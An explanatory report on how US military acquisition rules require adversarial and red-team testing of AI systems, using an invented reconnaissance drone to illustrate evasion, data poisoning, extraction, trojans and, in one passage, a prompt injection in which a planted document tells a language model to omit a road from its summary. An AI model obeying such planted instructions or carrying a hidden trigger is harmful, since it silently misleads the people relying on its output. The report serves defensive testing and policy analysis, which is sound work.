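# Adversarial and Red-Team Testing in Military AI Acquisition

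## What adversarial testing is and where it fits in buying a weapon

Adversarial testing examines a system by imitating someone who wants it to fail. In military acquisition, the process by which armed forces specify, buy and field equipment, testers may break into a weapon's networks, send troops to fight it, or give its software inputs designed to mislead it. The practice is older than AI, but AI adds a new target, the trained model. A model's behavior comes largely from its training data, so an enemy can try to corrupt that data as well as deceive the sensors that supply the model in the field.

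Most of the public record is American, and the US defense department currently has two names. President Trump's order of 5 September 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Restoring the United States Department of War* (2025), lets the Department of Defense use "Department of War" as a secondary title in correspondence, public statements and other non-statutory documents. Statutes keep the old name until Congress changes them. AP's *House votes for Department of War renaming* (2026) reported that on 22 July 2026 the House passed a defense bill containing the change. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) noted that, as of 17 November, Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final version. The legal name is therefore unchanged, and "Defense Department" or "DoD" below refers to the institution under either title.

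The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which issues guidance on testing AI, also changed its name, becoming the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* attributes the change to a presidential order requiring agencies to write "super intelligence" for "artificial intelligence" in non-statutory documents. The office's existing programs continue. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reported that experts were urging the Pentagon to publish more about the office, as it had under the earlier name.

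### From requirement to fielding

A weapon begins as a requirement, a statement of what forces need to be able to do. A program manager then runs the project, and an official called the milestone decision authority decides at set points whether it may continue. *Operational Testing*, from the Defense Acquisition University (DAU), lays out the standard American route for major systems, which runs roughly as follows.

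| Step | What it opens | Who decides | Evidence from testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The search for a solution | Military leaders; for joint needs, the Joint Requirements Oversight Council advises the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | None yet, though testers advise on wording |
| Milestone A | Prototype contracts and early design | Milestone decision authority | A first test master plan |
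| Milestone B | Development contracts and full design | Milestone decision authority | Prototype results, sometimes an early operational assessment |
| Milestone C | Production in small numbers | Milestone decision authority | Developmental tests and usually an operational assessment |
| Full-rate production | Large orders and wide fielding | Milestone decision authority | Initial operational test |

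Testers have a say in the first row because they can't later measure a system against a vague requirement. DoD Instruction 5000.98 (DoD, 2024), the main rule on operational testing, therefore has test planning start alongside the acquisition strategy, early enough to shape the requirements and contracts. This timing matters a good deal for an AI system because a supplier may be unwilling to let the buyer inspect training data or attack a copy of the model if the contract never mentioned it.

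Developmental tests take place during design and are meant to find faults while repair is still fairly cheap. Contractors run some and government engineers run others. Operational tests come later. An operational test agency has trained users, with cyber defenders where the system needs them, operate production-representative equipment under conditions and threats like those of war. DAU explains that, for programs on the oversight list, the law allows the developer's employees to take part in operational tests only in the roles they would fill in combat. The operational test office must also approve the plans for those tests in writing before they start.

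DoD's instruction bars the largest programs, known as major defense acquisition programs, from going beyond low-rate production until the operational test office has sent its report on the initial operational test to the Secretary and to the defense committees of Congress. The report does not have to be favorable, and the milestone decision authority can still choose to buy a system that did badly.

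The people who hold that authority are changing. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has renamed the military's acquisition system the Warfighting Acquisition System, with the stated aim of urgent delivery, ExecutiveGov reported. In the Air Force, program executive officers became portfolio acquisition executives on 4 July 2026. AFACPO's *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)* (2026) records that the memorandum making this change also delegates milestone decision authority.

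### When the faster routes put the tests

Many AI systems will never travel the whole of that path. DoD's instruction covers several quicker routes, and three of them move the tests.

The middle tier of acquisition is for rapid prototyping and rapid fielding. Because its schedule leaves little time for planning once work begins, a program must have its test strategy and the relevant test plans to enter. If the program is on the oversight list, the operational test office must approve these documents by the end of the planning phase. Testers therefore have to decide early which attacks to try, possibly before anyone has chosen a model.

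On the software pathway, a program must deliver a first usable increment within a year of committing funds, then add new capabilities at least once a year. Operational testers watch the developer's tests throughout the development pipeline, as far as their resources allow, and judge which results they can reuse. A release may get a full initial operational test or a lighter operational assessment, depending on how critical it is to the mission. Each update can bring a new model, which may be vulnerable to attacks that failed against the old one.

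The urgent route serves needs that the military can meet in under two years. Some testing happens before the decision to produce and deploy a system. The rest may happen after deployment, as part of an assessment that informs the later decision on what to do with the system. Troops may therefore be using a system in combat before adversarial testing is finished.

### Red teams, opposing forces and attacks on the model

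People often use "red-teaming" to refer to several different activities, and an invented example helps to separate them. Suppose an army is buying a small reconnaissance drone. An onboard vision model examines the camera's pictures, marks objects it classifies as military vehicles, and radios their positions to a ground station, where a soldier confirms or rejects each detection. The supplier trained the model partly on public images and will retrain it on pictures from the drone's flights. In ordinary tests, the model finds 95 of every 100 vehicles.

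A cyber red team attacks the networks and software around the model. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) notice *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) repeats the National Institute of Standards and Technology's definition of a red team as a group authorized to emulate an adversary's attack on an organization's security, to show what a successful attack does and what works for the defenders. In the drone's case, the red team might find that a maintenance laptop still has its factory password and that an intruder could use it to delete confirmed positions from the ground station, even though the model had worked perfectly. Tests of the model alone would miss this flaw because they don't include the laptop, and a field exercise would miss it because the maneuvering troops would have no reason to touch the laptop.

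An opposing force fights the drone as an enemy unit would. Its troops move in bad weather, park under trees, set out cheap decoys and jam the radio. The model might mark decoys as well as real vehicles, leaving the soldier at the ground station so far behind in sorting them that confirmed positions arrive ten minutes after the vehicles have left. This weakness comes from the workload and the delay, and it appears only when a crew carries out a mission against an opponent trying to stop it. Penetration testing of the network and laboratory testing of the model could both miss it.

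Adversarial machine-learning tests target the model itself. Testers search for inputs that produce the wrong answer, using a copy of the model if they have one. They might find a painted pattern that makes the model overlook a truck that any soldier could see. An opposing force would be unlikely to find the pattern by chance, and a cyber red team wouldn't need it, because the attack enters through the camera rather than the network.

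In practice, these categories overlap. Camouflage is ordinary fieldcraft but can also fool a model, so an opposing force that uses it may attack the model without meaning to. A cyber intrusion can be the first step towards tampering with the model. In *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), which reviewed Air Force testing, the National Academies judged that conventional cyber threats "frequently dominate" the new AI-specific ones. On that view, a program would be wrong to spend its whole adversarial testing budget on trick images.

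### What an attacker needs, and what harm follows

Attacks on models fall into a few classes, and for a tester the useful distinction between them is access.

Evasion means changing what a deployed model senses or receives so that it gives a wrong output. In the simplest case, the attacker only needs to control part of the scene, as an enemy always does with its own vehicles. Knowledge of the model makes it much easier to find a change that works. A drone may fail to detect a disguised truck, but the model itself is unaltered, so the harm lasts only as long as the deception.

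Poisoning means corrupting a model's training data so that the model behaves as the attacker wants. The attacker has to reach the data or its labels, whether by breaking in, by planting material in public collections, or by arranging what the drone photographs before its next retraining, which requires no intrusion. Poisoning does wider harm than evasion because every drone that runs the retrained model has the fault.

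Extraction is the theft of information about a model or its data. An attacker sends the model many inputs and studies the outputs to infer its inner workings or the examples it was trained on. The National Academies discuss this mainly as model inversion and consider it effective even with limited access. The drone keeps working as before, but the attacker can use what they learned to improve a later evasion attack.

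A trojan is a behavior hidden in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Attackers have to plant it, through poisoned training data or a model from a compromised supplier, and later present the trigger. A drone with a trojan might detect vehicles reliably for months, then ignore any with a certain marking.

Attacks that depend on inside knowledge of a model may be less practical in the field than in a laboratory, but a buyer still has reason to worry about them. The National Academies found that existing research concentrated on attackers with unimpeded access to the model, and thought such attacks unlikely to be practical against deployed Air Force systems with normal protections. Two years later, DARPA still described most demonstrations as laboratory work in which researchers had complete control of the data. Both are reasons to treat alarming laboratory results with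 caution. But the National Academies acknowledge in the same chapter that attacks transfer, so an enemy can develop one on a model it has and try it on one it doesn't. Some of the drones will also come down on enemy ground. Unless the designers have protected the model against capture, the enemy may then have a copy to study.

### Accuracy and resistance to attack

Adversarial tests are needed separately because a high accuracy score doesn't show that a model can resist attack. An ordinary accuracy test estimates how often the model is right under the conditions its users expect. In an adversarial test, testers search for changes an enemy could make that would cause the model to fail. The drone might find 95 of 100 vehicles in an ordinary test and only 40 of 100 once testers have added the painted pattern, and both figures could be correct. But the second figure means little unless the testers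 also state how large the pattern was, what they knew about the model, and how many tries they had.

Tests in rain or dust, or with a dirty lens, fall between ordinary and adversarial testing. They measure robustness to natural conditions, which matters to any user, but they don't involve an opponent who studies the model and picks the worst input.

The Defense Department's developmental test office doubts that engineers can test a machine learning system at a few points and infer its behavior in between, as they often can with other machines. DoD's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* attributes the difficulty to outputs that can change chaotically after small changes in input, and to the lack of an underlying theory that would justify filling the gaps between test points. It calls for testing to continue after fielding, and acknowledges that formal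 developmental test policy for AI was not yet available. Operational testing does have its own manual, number 5000.101 (DoD, 2024).

Accuracy tests still catch some attacks. If poisoning has made the model less accurate overall, a test on images that the developers held back from training should reveal the drop, unless the attacker has tampered with those images too. Trojans are harder to catch because a model with a trojan can score as well as a clean one until the trigger appears, and the National Academies call testing against all possible triggers intractable. They suggest that testers simulate such an attack and check whether a separate monitor detects the failure.

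One successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed search shows only that these testers, with this much time and access, did not find one. Fixing a weakness can also have drawbacks. The National Academies observed that accuracy often falls as resistance to attack improves, and that defenses built for known attacks do not stop new ones. An army could harden the drone against last year's pattern and end up with a model that finds fewer vehicles in ordinary use.

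A buyer deciding on the drone would therefore want several kinds of evidence. Written rules show which tests were required, and a threat analysis shows why the plan includes some attacks and omits others. Laboratory trials with planted trojans can show how often a detector distinguishes tampered models from clean ones when the experimenters already know which are which. Robustness measurements show how accurate a model remains under an attack of stated strength. Field exercises test whether attackers can still spoil the mission outdoors, with a crew at work and without the free access they would have in a laboratory. Crowdsourced tests show what many outsiders can find in a limited time, but the number of faults they find doesn't indicate how often an enemy would succeed. Official test records show how many systems face such attacks and how late in the program, and audits can establish whether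 anyone fixed the faults before the equipment reached its users.

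## What the written rules require

American rules on adversarial testing differ in how binding they are. Congress sets broad duties in statute. The Defense Department turns these into instructions and manuals, which bind its own organizations, and also publishes guidebooks that suggest methods. In *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, Jordan and Sparrow (2025) made the same distinction between instructions and manuals, which set out what programs have to do, and guidebooks, which fill in the detail. Within a manual, "must" and "will" impose a duty, whereas "may" and "consider" leave the choice to the people running the program.

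These documents are mostly written for government staff. A company hands over its training data, or lets testers into its laboratory, because its contract requires it to, so much of the text covers what program managers should put in those contracts.

Policy shows what officials decided should happen. A program required to attack its model can still run out of time or obtain an exception, so only test records can establish how often the attacks took place.

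### The six phases of cyber testing

The AI rules build on older rules for cyber testing. The Department of Defense (2020) guidebook on cyber testing divides the work into six phases. The first four belong to developmental testing and the last two to operational testing.

| Phase | Purpose | Usual timing | Participants | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Understand the requirements | Establish what the system must withstand and whether testers can measure it | Before the main contracts | Program office, engineers, testers | Input to the test master plan and contracts |
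| 2. Characterize the attack surface | Map the routes an attacker could take | Early design, with updates as the design changes | The same group, with intelligence support | A map of attack routes and priorities for testing |
| 3. Cooperative vulnerability identification | Find and repair weaknesses with the developer's help | During development | Developers and cyber testers | A list of weaknesses, and fixes |
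| 4. Adversarial developmental test | Attack a fairly mature system to see what harm follows | Before the production decision | A team imitating the enemy, with developers on hand | Evidence of mission effects, and faults to repair before operational testing |
| 5. Cooperative assessment | Catalogue weaknesses in the system's operational setting | Before the adversarial assessment | Operational test agency, cyber testers, program office | A record of exposures, which the red team can use |
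| 6. Adversarial assessment | Learn whether a unit can complete its mission under attack | Around the initial operational test | Red team, users, cyber defenders, operational test agency | Findings for the operational test report |

For the reconnaissance drone, phase 1 would begin with checking that the requirements are worded so that testers can measure them. A tester can measure whether a soldier is able to restore deleted positions within ten minutes, but not whether the ground station is "secure." *DoW Manual 5000.103* (2026), the Department of War manual that now governs cyber developmental testing, requires a program manager to set up a cyber working group when the project starts, or before any contractual commitment or first request for proposals. The group must check that requirements are measurable and suggest changes where they aren't.

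In Phase 2, the manual has the working group look for every way into the system through communications, network connections, software, hardware, the supply chain and human interaction, and draw the result as a diagram. For the drone, the diagram would include the radio link, the maintenance laptop, the supplier's computers and the public images in the training set. A mission-based risk assessment then ranks the possible attacks by the damage they could do to the mission.

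In phase 3, testers work openly with the developer, scanning for known faults and testing whatever the developer suspects is weak. In phase 4, they act as an attacker would, while there is still time to change the design. The 2026 manual keeps both styles and allows testers to mix them in one event, a practice known as purple-team testing. Under the manual, adversarial testers also collaborate with the program to make good use of short test periods.

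The manual forbids testers to leave out a component or alter the plan because they know the component will fail. The team must also verify its fixes before the final readiness review for operational testing. Without that deadline, operational testers could spend their limited time rediscovering faults that the developer had already promised to repair.

The numbered sequence has since become less strict. A June 2023 briefing by defense test officials, hosted by the Cybersecurity and Information Systems Information Analysis Center (CSIAC, 2023), included a diagram that mapped the six phases onto a planned iterative process. Testers would use data from any suitable event, including automated and continuous tests, and add dedicated tests where they needed more data. Manual 5000.103 follows this approach, with a repeating cycle of planning, preparing, executing, evaluating and reporting. For a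 drone whose software changes every few months, a cycle is more realistic than going through six steps once. It also makes it harder for an outsider to tell whether a program has done the equivalent of phase 4, because no single event has to be labeled phase 4.

### How the cooperative and adversarial assessments work

A memorandum that the operational test office (DOT&E) issued on 3 April 2018 gave the two operational assessments their authority. In guidance published the following month, DOT&E (2018) said the test setting needed to include users, equipment, network defenders, administrators, the help desk, training, written procedures and other systems that exchange information with the one under test. This breadth is sensible because an intruder can defeat a system by persuading the help desk to reset a password, without breaking its encryption.

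The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.99* (2024), effective on 9 December 2024, absorbed and canceled that memorandum. The new manual covers bombs, bullets, jamming, chemical agents and other threats as well as cyber attacks, and it uses the broader terms "cooperative testing" and "adversarial testing." The services still use the older names. For example, the Navy's operational test force, OPTEVFOR (2025), listed the Cooperative Vulnerability and Penetration Assessment and the Adversarial Assessment in its cyber handbook of October 2025.

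In cooperative testing, testers try to defeat a system's security features under conditions agreed with the system's owner. They can ask for passwords, diagrams and explanations. They might find the factory password on the drone's maintenance laptop this way, and nobody has to fly a mission for them to do so. The aim is to find as many weaknesses as possible, and working in secret would only slow the testers down.

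Adversarial testing adds a unit carrying out a mission and a red team trying to stop it. Soldiers use the drone to find vehicles while defenders watch the network. Under Manual 5000.99, the operational test agency represents the enemy's most likely and most dangerous courses of action, both based on validated intelligence. Testers may use known weaknesses as well as new ones, and have some freedom to explore within the limits of safety, law and the test plan.

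The meaning of a red-team result depends on the access the team starts with. The manual defines three starting points: an attacker with neither physical nor logical access, one with both, and one with access to the network but not to the equipment. Testers must try each one that applies to the system. An attack on the drone that works only for someone who already has the maintenance laptop still deserves attention, but the remedy may be to lock the laptop away.

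#### The data testers collect

Planners must describe beforehand how they will record what the attackers and defenders do. The manual's list of attacker data includes logs, maps of the attackers' actions and the output of their tools. Testers also need the defenders' logs, the versions of the defensive tools, and an account of what the defenders did during and after the attack. They also have to assess how much the defenders knew in advance, since people who know when to expect an intrusion will probably notice it.

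Testers also measure how an attack affects the mission. If the red team deletes positions from the drone's ground station, testers would want to know how many vehicles the unit lost track of and for how long. The manual organizes this evidence around whether the system and its users can prevent an attack, limit its effects and recover from them. Testers can't judge this by counting vulnerabilities, because one flaw could end the mission and fifty others might not affect it.

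The Department of War's developmental manual has a similar list for test reports, which must disclose any use of "white cards." With a white card, the test's controllers give the attackers something they have not gained themselves, such as access to a network. This saves time and lets a test reach the later stages of an attack. Readers of red-team results should look for this disclosure, because a mission failure that follows from a white card shows what an enemy could do after getting in but gives little evidence of how hard it would be to get in.

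For programs on the oversight list, test organizations must send their plans to the operational test office at least 30 calendar days before a test. Manual 5000.99 also has a table of activities that programs repeat for each acquisition decision. The table includes cooperative testing but lists adversarial events as "Pathway Dependent." The manual elsewhere requires programs to include adversarial tests in integrated or operational testing, but because of this entry, a new decision or release won't always involve a new adversarial test.

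### What the AI manual adds

Manual 5000.101, effective on the same day as the survivability manual, extends this process to AI. Its central requirement is in the paragraph on live-fire testing, a term that once mainly meant firing munitions at equipment. DoD requires survivability and lethality testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems to include "counter-AI techniques, data poisoning, interrogation, evasion, and extraction." Testers must also consider how the data, the model and the sensors enlarge the attack surface.

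A plan for the drone would therefore need to cover corrupted training images, vehicles disguised to deceive the camera, and attempts to learn about the model by sending it many inputs. The manual does not define "counter-AI techniques," so the term could be a heading for the other four categories or a fifth category. It defines evasion broadly, to include any deliberate attempt to manipulate or deceive an AI system so that it gives inaccurate results or fails to perform its function.

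The glossary oddly defines extraction as retrieving "specific information or features from data using AI techniques," which describes ordinary data analysis. Stealing information about a model is closer to what the glossary calls "interrogation," the questioning of an AI system to obtain information. A test team that knows the research literature will understand the meaning that was presumably intended, but a contractor could cite the glossary's wording to justify a narrow reading.

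The manual defines poisoning as manipulation of the data used for training, validation or testing. This covers a trojan planted through the training images, but it doesn't clearly cover one that a supplier inserts by altering the finished model's parameters, the numbers that determine its outputs. The manual also doesn't mention trojans or backdoors by name. The definition is helpful in including test data, since tampered test images can hide poisoning.

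#### What is compulsory, and at what level

Under the manual, testing a model on its own "may include" a check of its performance under adversarial attack, but testing it as part of the complete system "must" include, among other things, an evaluation of the consequences of errors and vulnerabilities. The survivability paragraph, with its compulsory list of attacks, likewise applies to systems.

A program could therefore satisfy much of the manual without attacking the drone's vision model in isolation. This emphasis is defensible, because a painted pattern that defeats the model may do no harm if the soldier at the ground station can still see the truck. But if the crew misses the truck in a field test, testers who never attacked the model separately will find it harder to tell whether the pattern, the radio delay or the soldier's workload was responsible.

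The manual sets no minimum for robust accuracy, no maximum for attack success rate, no required number of attempts and no standard assumption about what the attacker knows. A tester could try one crude pattern, or spend months searching with full access to the model, and enter "evasion" on the report in either case. The test master plan must include program-specific metrics, so the severity of the test depends largely on what each program and its testers agree on.

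#### Access to the data and the model

The manual is most concrete about access. The program manager must ensure that operational testers can see the training data, the information describing them, and the model's technical specifications. The manager must also work with the developer to make the relevant datasets, trained models and data rights available to the wider test team.

Test organizations advise the manager on contract terms, including those covering the developer's computing environment, the model's architecture and trained parameters, and the developer's training settings. Having the parameters would let testers calculate which small changes to an image do the most damage, which is much faster than guessing. Testers who have only the model's outputs can still attack it, but a failed attack tells them less.

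The manual also describes two test datasets. Developers and testers share the first so that both can evaluate the model consistently. Testers withhold the second from the developer, and it must have no examples in common with the training, validation or shared test data. They can include unfamiliar conditions and faulty inputs in it. The program manager and the testers jointly appoint a trusted agent to help develop and maintain the test data.

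This arrangement makes it harder for a supplier to train a model to pass the test. But like other accuracy tests, it will probably miss a trojan unless the independent images contain the trigger.

The rules also cover retraining. Test plans must state when and how often the models learn, and whether they learn during the test. The program manager must have criteria for ordering new tests after fielding, and testers must support ways to return a system to an earlier version if it starts to behave badly. For the drone, which learns from pictures taken on its own flights, these rules could matter more than a single evasion test before purchase.

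### What the exclusion of generative AI leaves uncovered

Manual 5000.101 focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples that people have labeled. DoD excluded reinforcement learning, generative AI and "other advanced types of AI," and promised to update the manual when test procedures for them mature. The decision reflects a technical problem that DoD acknowledges on its AI testing page, where it says the methods and tools are still emerging.

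Reinforcement learning trains a model through trial and reward, often in a simulator, and suits tasks such as maneuvering an aircraft. There may be no labeled pictures to inspect or withhold, so the manual's system of separate datasets fits badly. An enemy pilot might also push such a model into a poor maneuver by flying in a way that never came up in training, without tampering with its sensor data.

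Suppose the army adds a language model to the drone's ground station to summarize the day's detections and captured documents. An enemy could leave a document containing instructions for the model, such as to omit a certain road from the summary. This attack, called prompt injection, seems to fall under the manual's broad definition of evasion. But the manual doesn't apply to generative AI, which includes language models and other models that produce content such as text or images. It therefore doesn't require anyone to try the attack, obtain the model's training data, or keep an independent set of test questions.

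The manual's boundary is awkward for a system that combines a vision model with a language model. It covers the drone's vision model, which testers must assess together with the other parts of the system, but excludes the language model. A cautious program would test the two models together, because a correct detection has little value if the language model's summary omits it. A program short of money could use the exclusion to justify skipping that test. The manual adds to the confusion by requiring test plans to account for "hallucinations," which its glossary defines as nonsensical or unfaithful generated content, a failure mainly associated with the models it excludes.

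The excluded systems are still subject to other tests. Manual 5000.99 covers the department's systems in general, and operational testers must examine whether users can complete their missions under attack. Manual 5000.103 also has no exclusion for generative AI, and it includes natural language processing among its examples of AI. For the excluded systems, however, operational testing lacks a binding list of AI-specific attacks and the access to data and models needed to carry them out.

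### The guidebooks and the 2026 developmental manual

Since December 2024 the department has added more guidance on developmental testing than binding rules. The documents compare as follows.

| Document | Date | Force | Treatment of attacks on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoD Manual 5000.101 | December 2024 | Binding | Survivability tests of covered systems must include the listed attacks |
| Guidebook for AI-enabled systems | February 2025 | Advice | Concerned with how AI changes testing, including data and visibility into models |
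| Guidebook for autonomous systems | September 2025 | Advice | Adversarial testing is one of several recommended methods |
| Manual 5000.103 | February 2026 | Binding | The cyber working group uses a table that includes poisoning and extraction |

The Department of Defense office that oversees developmental testing issued the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* in 2025. Jordan and Sparrow's webinar on the guidebook covered how AI might change testing, how teams develop AI, how to check and validate its data, the use of synthetic data, and how much of a model testers can see. They also invited people to take part in a second version. That invitation suits a field whose methods are changing, but it also shows that the guidebook has limited authority. A tester can cite it to support a request for access to a model, but the program manager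 can decline without breaking a rule.

The Department of Defense (2025) lists adversarial testing among its methods for planning and running tests of autonomous systems. The list also includes continuous testing; runtime assurance, which uses a separate mechanism to keep a system within safe limits as it operates; and cognitive instrumentation, which records what the software perceives and decides. Combining these methods makes sense for a weapon that moves by itself, because if an attack sends it towards the wrong object, a recording of its internal decisions can show whether it failed to see the right one or saw it and chose badly. The department also warns in its guidebook that its models and measures for teams of people and autonomous machines are not yet comprehensive or mature, so testers may lack an accepted way to score human performance in such a test.

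Manual 5000.103 is more binding but covers AI in much less detail. Its only appendix on the testing process deals with cyber planning and reporting in general. AI appears there as one row in a table of attack surfaces, alongside cloud services and supply chains. The row lists three actions, each beginning with "consider," that concern poisoning of training data and model parameters, altered analytics and other attacks, and extraction of the model. The working group must use the table when it maps the attack surface, but the table does not require any particular attack.

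Even so, the row names model parameters, so it covers a case that the operational manual leaves unclear, in which a supplier or intruder tampers with a finished model without touching the training images. The manual's entry on threat hunting, the search for hidden intruders or malicious code, includes automated inputs meant to set off "hidden triggers." The entry was evidently written for software in general, and the technique may work poorly on a vision model with an enormous number of possible triggers. The entry would still give a test team a basis in the text for looking for them.

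A cyber developmental test guidebook accompanies the manual. The outline of its version 3, shown in a July 2025 briefing, lists thirteen appendices, including ones on staffing, threat assessment and the attack surface (CSIAC, 2025). Anything these appendices add on AI is advisory. The department has therefore put its binding list of AI attacks in the rules for operational testing, which comes late. It has left most of the AI-specific detail for developmental testing, when repairs are cheaper, to guidance.

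Manual 5000.103 strengthens developmental testing in ways that indirectly help with AI. Programs must do cyber developmental testing before every decision to authorize a system to operate on military networks. The test team must be independent of the developers, and government staff must at least observe the contractor's own cyber tests. Contracts should give the government access to the contractor's facilities, laboratories and digital models, and should settle who repairs the product if the government rejects it. These terms don't mention training data, so a program buying a model would need to add terms that cover it, either under Manual 5000.101 or on its own initiative.

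### Which rules still apply

Much of this framework predates the department's renaming and the acquisition reforms that began in 2025, so parts of it may no longer be in force. There is good evidence that the rules for developmental testing still are. The department approved Manual 5000.103 under its new secondary name on 19 February 2026, and made it effective six days later. The manual is based on DoD Instruction 5000.89, the older rule for test and evaluation, and applies to every acquisition pathway and to technology that has not yet become a formal program.

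The Department of War's *DoW Cyber Table Top Guide* (2026) describes one method of mission-based risk assessment. Its change record shows that officials revised the guide in March 2026 to match the new manual and version 3.1 of the cyber developmental test guidebook. The department's public page *Operational Resilience in Cyberspace* states that all systems and services require cyber developmental testing, but still uses the manual's provisional number, 5000.UY.

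The rules for operational testing are harder to confirm as current because the main manuals date from December 2024. They cover software (5000.96), survivability and lethality (5000.99), test master plans (5000.100), AI and autonomy (5000.101), and checking simulations (5000.102). The AI manual relies on the others. For example, it refers testers to 5000.96 for readiness reviews, analysis and reporting. Manual 5000.103 states that developmental cyber tests do not replace operational or full-spectrum survivability testing. This indicates that the department still regarded both as requirements in February 2026, which is indirect evidence that the 2024 manuals still apply. A program office would want to check the current text on the department's issuance site before relying on a particular paragraph.

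The reforms have changed who applies the rules. The Air Force's new portfolio acquisition executives, who now hold milestone decision authority, will weigh test results against a stated aim of urgent delivery. Under Manual 5000.101, the under secretary for acquisition enforces the manual only for systems on which that official is the decision authority. For other systems, the heads of the services and agencies comply with it through their own acquisition executives, program managers and test organizations.

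The operational test office can approve exceptions to Manuals 5000.99 and 5000.101 for programs on its oversight list. The under secretary for research and engineering can approve exceptions for developmental cyber tests on listed programs where the under secretary for acquisition is the decision authority. A missing evasion test could therefore mean that the program broke the rules, had an approved exception, or used a model the manual did not cover, and readers may not be able to tell which from the test report alone.

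The statutes behind these rules are broader and harder to waive. The manuals cite Section 139 of Title 10 of the US Code, which establishes the operational test office, and Sections 4171 and 4172, which cover operational, survivability and lethality testing. They cite Section 4172 together with Section 223 of the fiscal 2022 defense authorization act as a basis for testing whether covered systems survive in contested cyberspace. Section 238 of the fiscal 2019 act underlies the role of the former Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office in AI assurance policy. The list of five kinds of AI attack comes from the department's own manual, so officials can revise it without a vote in Congress. Congress could require tests against these attacks in the fiscal 2027 defense bill, which it had not yet passed in mid-November 2026.

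## Turning a threat analysis into a test plan

A test plan has to be far more specific than a rule. Manual 5000.101 calls for evasion and poisoning, among other attacks, but an enemy could disguise a vehicle or corrupt a set of training images in countless ways, and testers have time for only a few. Snyder, Bodine-Baron and colleagues (2022) faced the same problem in *Cyber Mission Thread Analysis*, a RAND study of Air Force weapons. They thought it impractical to assess every system and every mission, since each system has an enormous number of potential vulnerabilities. They considered an attack's effect on the mission the most important factor in deciding whether to fix a weakness or live with it.

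### Working back from the mission

Mission-based cyber risk assessment puts that idea into practice. The Department of War lists it as one of six recurring activities in planning a program's cyber tests. The other five feed into it: testers review the requirements, read current threat assessments, map the attack surface, help identify the functions essential to the mission, and gather the results of earlier tests. For the reconnaissance drone, the assessment might run as follows.

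1. The team sets out the mission as a series of tasks. A crew must fly the drone to the search area, detect vehicles, radio their positions, confirm them, and pass them to a commander while the vehicles are still there.
2. It lists the components that each task depends on. Detection depends on the camera, the vision model and the images that trained it. Confirmation depends on the soldier and the ground station, and also on the maintenance laptop, because someone using it can delete positions.
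3. For each component, the team proposes attacks and notes the access that each one needs. The enemy can repaint its own trucks whenever it likes, but it has to get hold of the laptop to use it.
4. It traces each attack forward to the mission. One painted truck may escape detection while the rest of the search goes on as normal. Corrupted training images could hide that type of truck from every drone in the army.
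5. It ranks the attacks by likelihood and consequence, and gives the highest-ranked ones the most test time.

Some teams rank attacks by expected loss, which is the chance that an attack succeeds multiplied by the share of the mission that would be lost if it did. Suppose the drone's team gives the laptop attack a 10% chance of success and expects to lose half the mission if it works, for an expected loss of 5%. The painted pattern has a 40% chance but would lose them only a tenth of the mission, so its expected loss is 4% and it ranks second. If the real chance of the laptop attack is 6%, its expected loss falls to 3% and the painted pattern ranks first.

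Estimates of the harm an attack would do are more reliable than estimates of its likelihood, because a team can check them in a simulation or a field trial. The likelihood depends on what an enemy will decide to do, and two groups of experts may well disagree about that. A test plan should record the reasoning behind each estimate so that someone can revise it when new intelligence arrives.

A program can carry out the assessment through a cyber table top, a discussion-based exercise that DoD (2019) described as "lightweight" but intellectually demanding. AME's *USAF Mission-Based Risk Assessment Process for Cyber* describes the Air Force's own process as suitable for use throughout a program's life. AI programs have particular reason to repeat the exercise, because each new model can change the ranking.

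A list made component by component can also miss attacks that work only in combination. In an example from a DOT&E briefing, a directed-energy weapon might only warm an aircraft's skin. A heat-seeking missile might be unlikely to lock on without an unusually hot spot. A flood of cyber or electronic traffic might interrupt communication inside the aircraft for a second at most. Each looks like a small risk, but the warm patch could give the missile its target, and the lost second could delay a warning. DOT&E concludes that testers can't easily work out this combined risk from separate tests of each requirement. In the drone's case, jamming that slows the radio and decoys that slow the soldier might each be tolerable but together make every position too old to use.

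### What the public catalogs contribute

In the third step above, the team can list only the attacks it knows about, and few acquisition offices employ specialists in adversarial machine learning. Two public catalogs can help.

#### MITRE ATLAS

MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, publishes ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems). ATLAS is a matrix with the same structure as ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalog of network intrusions. Each column names a tactic, meaning an attacker's goal, and lists techniques for achieving it. Version 2026.05 of the data file, dated 27 May, contains 16 tactics and 101 techniques (MITRE, 2026), and CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* counts 57 case studies in the same version. MITRE now issues updates monthly (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*), so a test plan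 needs to state which version it uses.

Fourteen of the tactics come from ATT&CK, because an intruder moving through a network towards a model behaves much like any other intruder. The other two are specific to AI. "AI Model Access" covers the access an attacker has to the model, from sending it queries to holding its parameters. "AI Attack Staging" covers preparation, such as building a substitute model on which to develop an attack. If the enemy recovers a crashed drone and uses its model to design a pattern, the recovery belongs under "AI Model Access" and the design work under "AI Attack Staging". ATLAS also has an entry for physical countermeasures. According to a copy held by MISP, a threat-sharing project, the entry includes printed patterns, disguises and decoys, as well as lights and lasers that interfere with sensors.

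According to MITRE (2023), the evidence for ATLAS comes from observations of real attacks and realistic demonstrations by AI red teams and security groups. These kinds of evidence differ in strength, and since September 2025 each technique has had a maturity level. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines a technique as "feasible" if it has worked in a research setting, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a red-team exercise or demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system, and "realized" if a threat actor has used it in a real incident. Users can filter the matrix by level.

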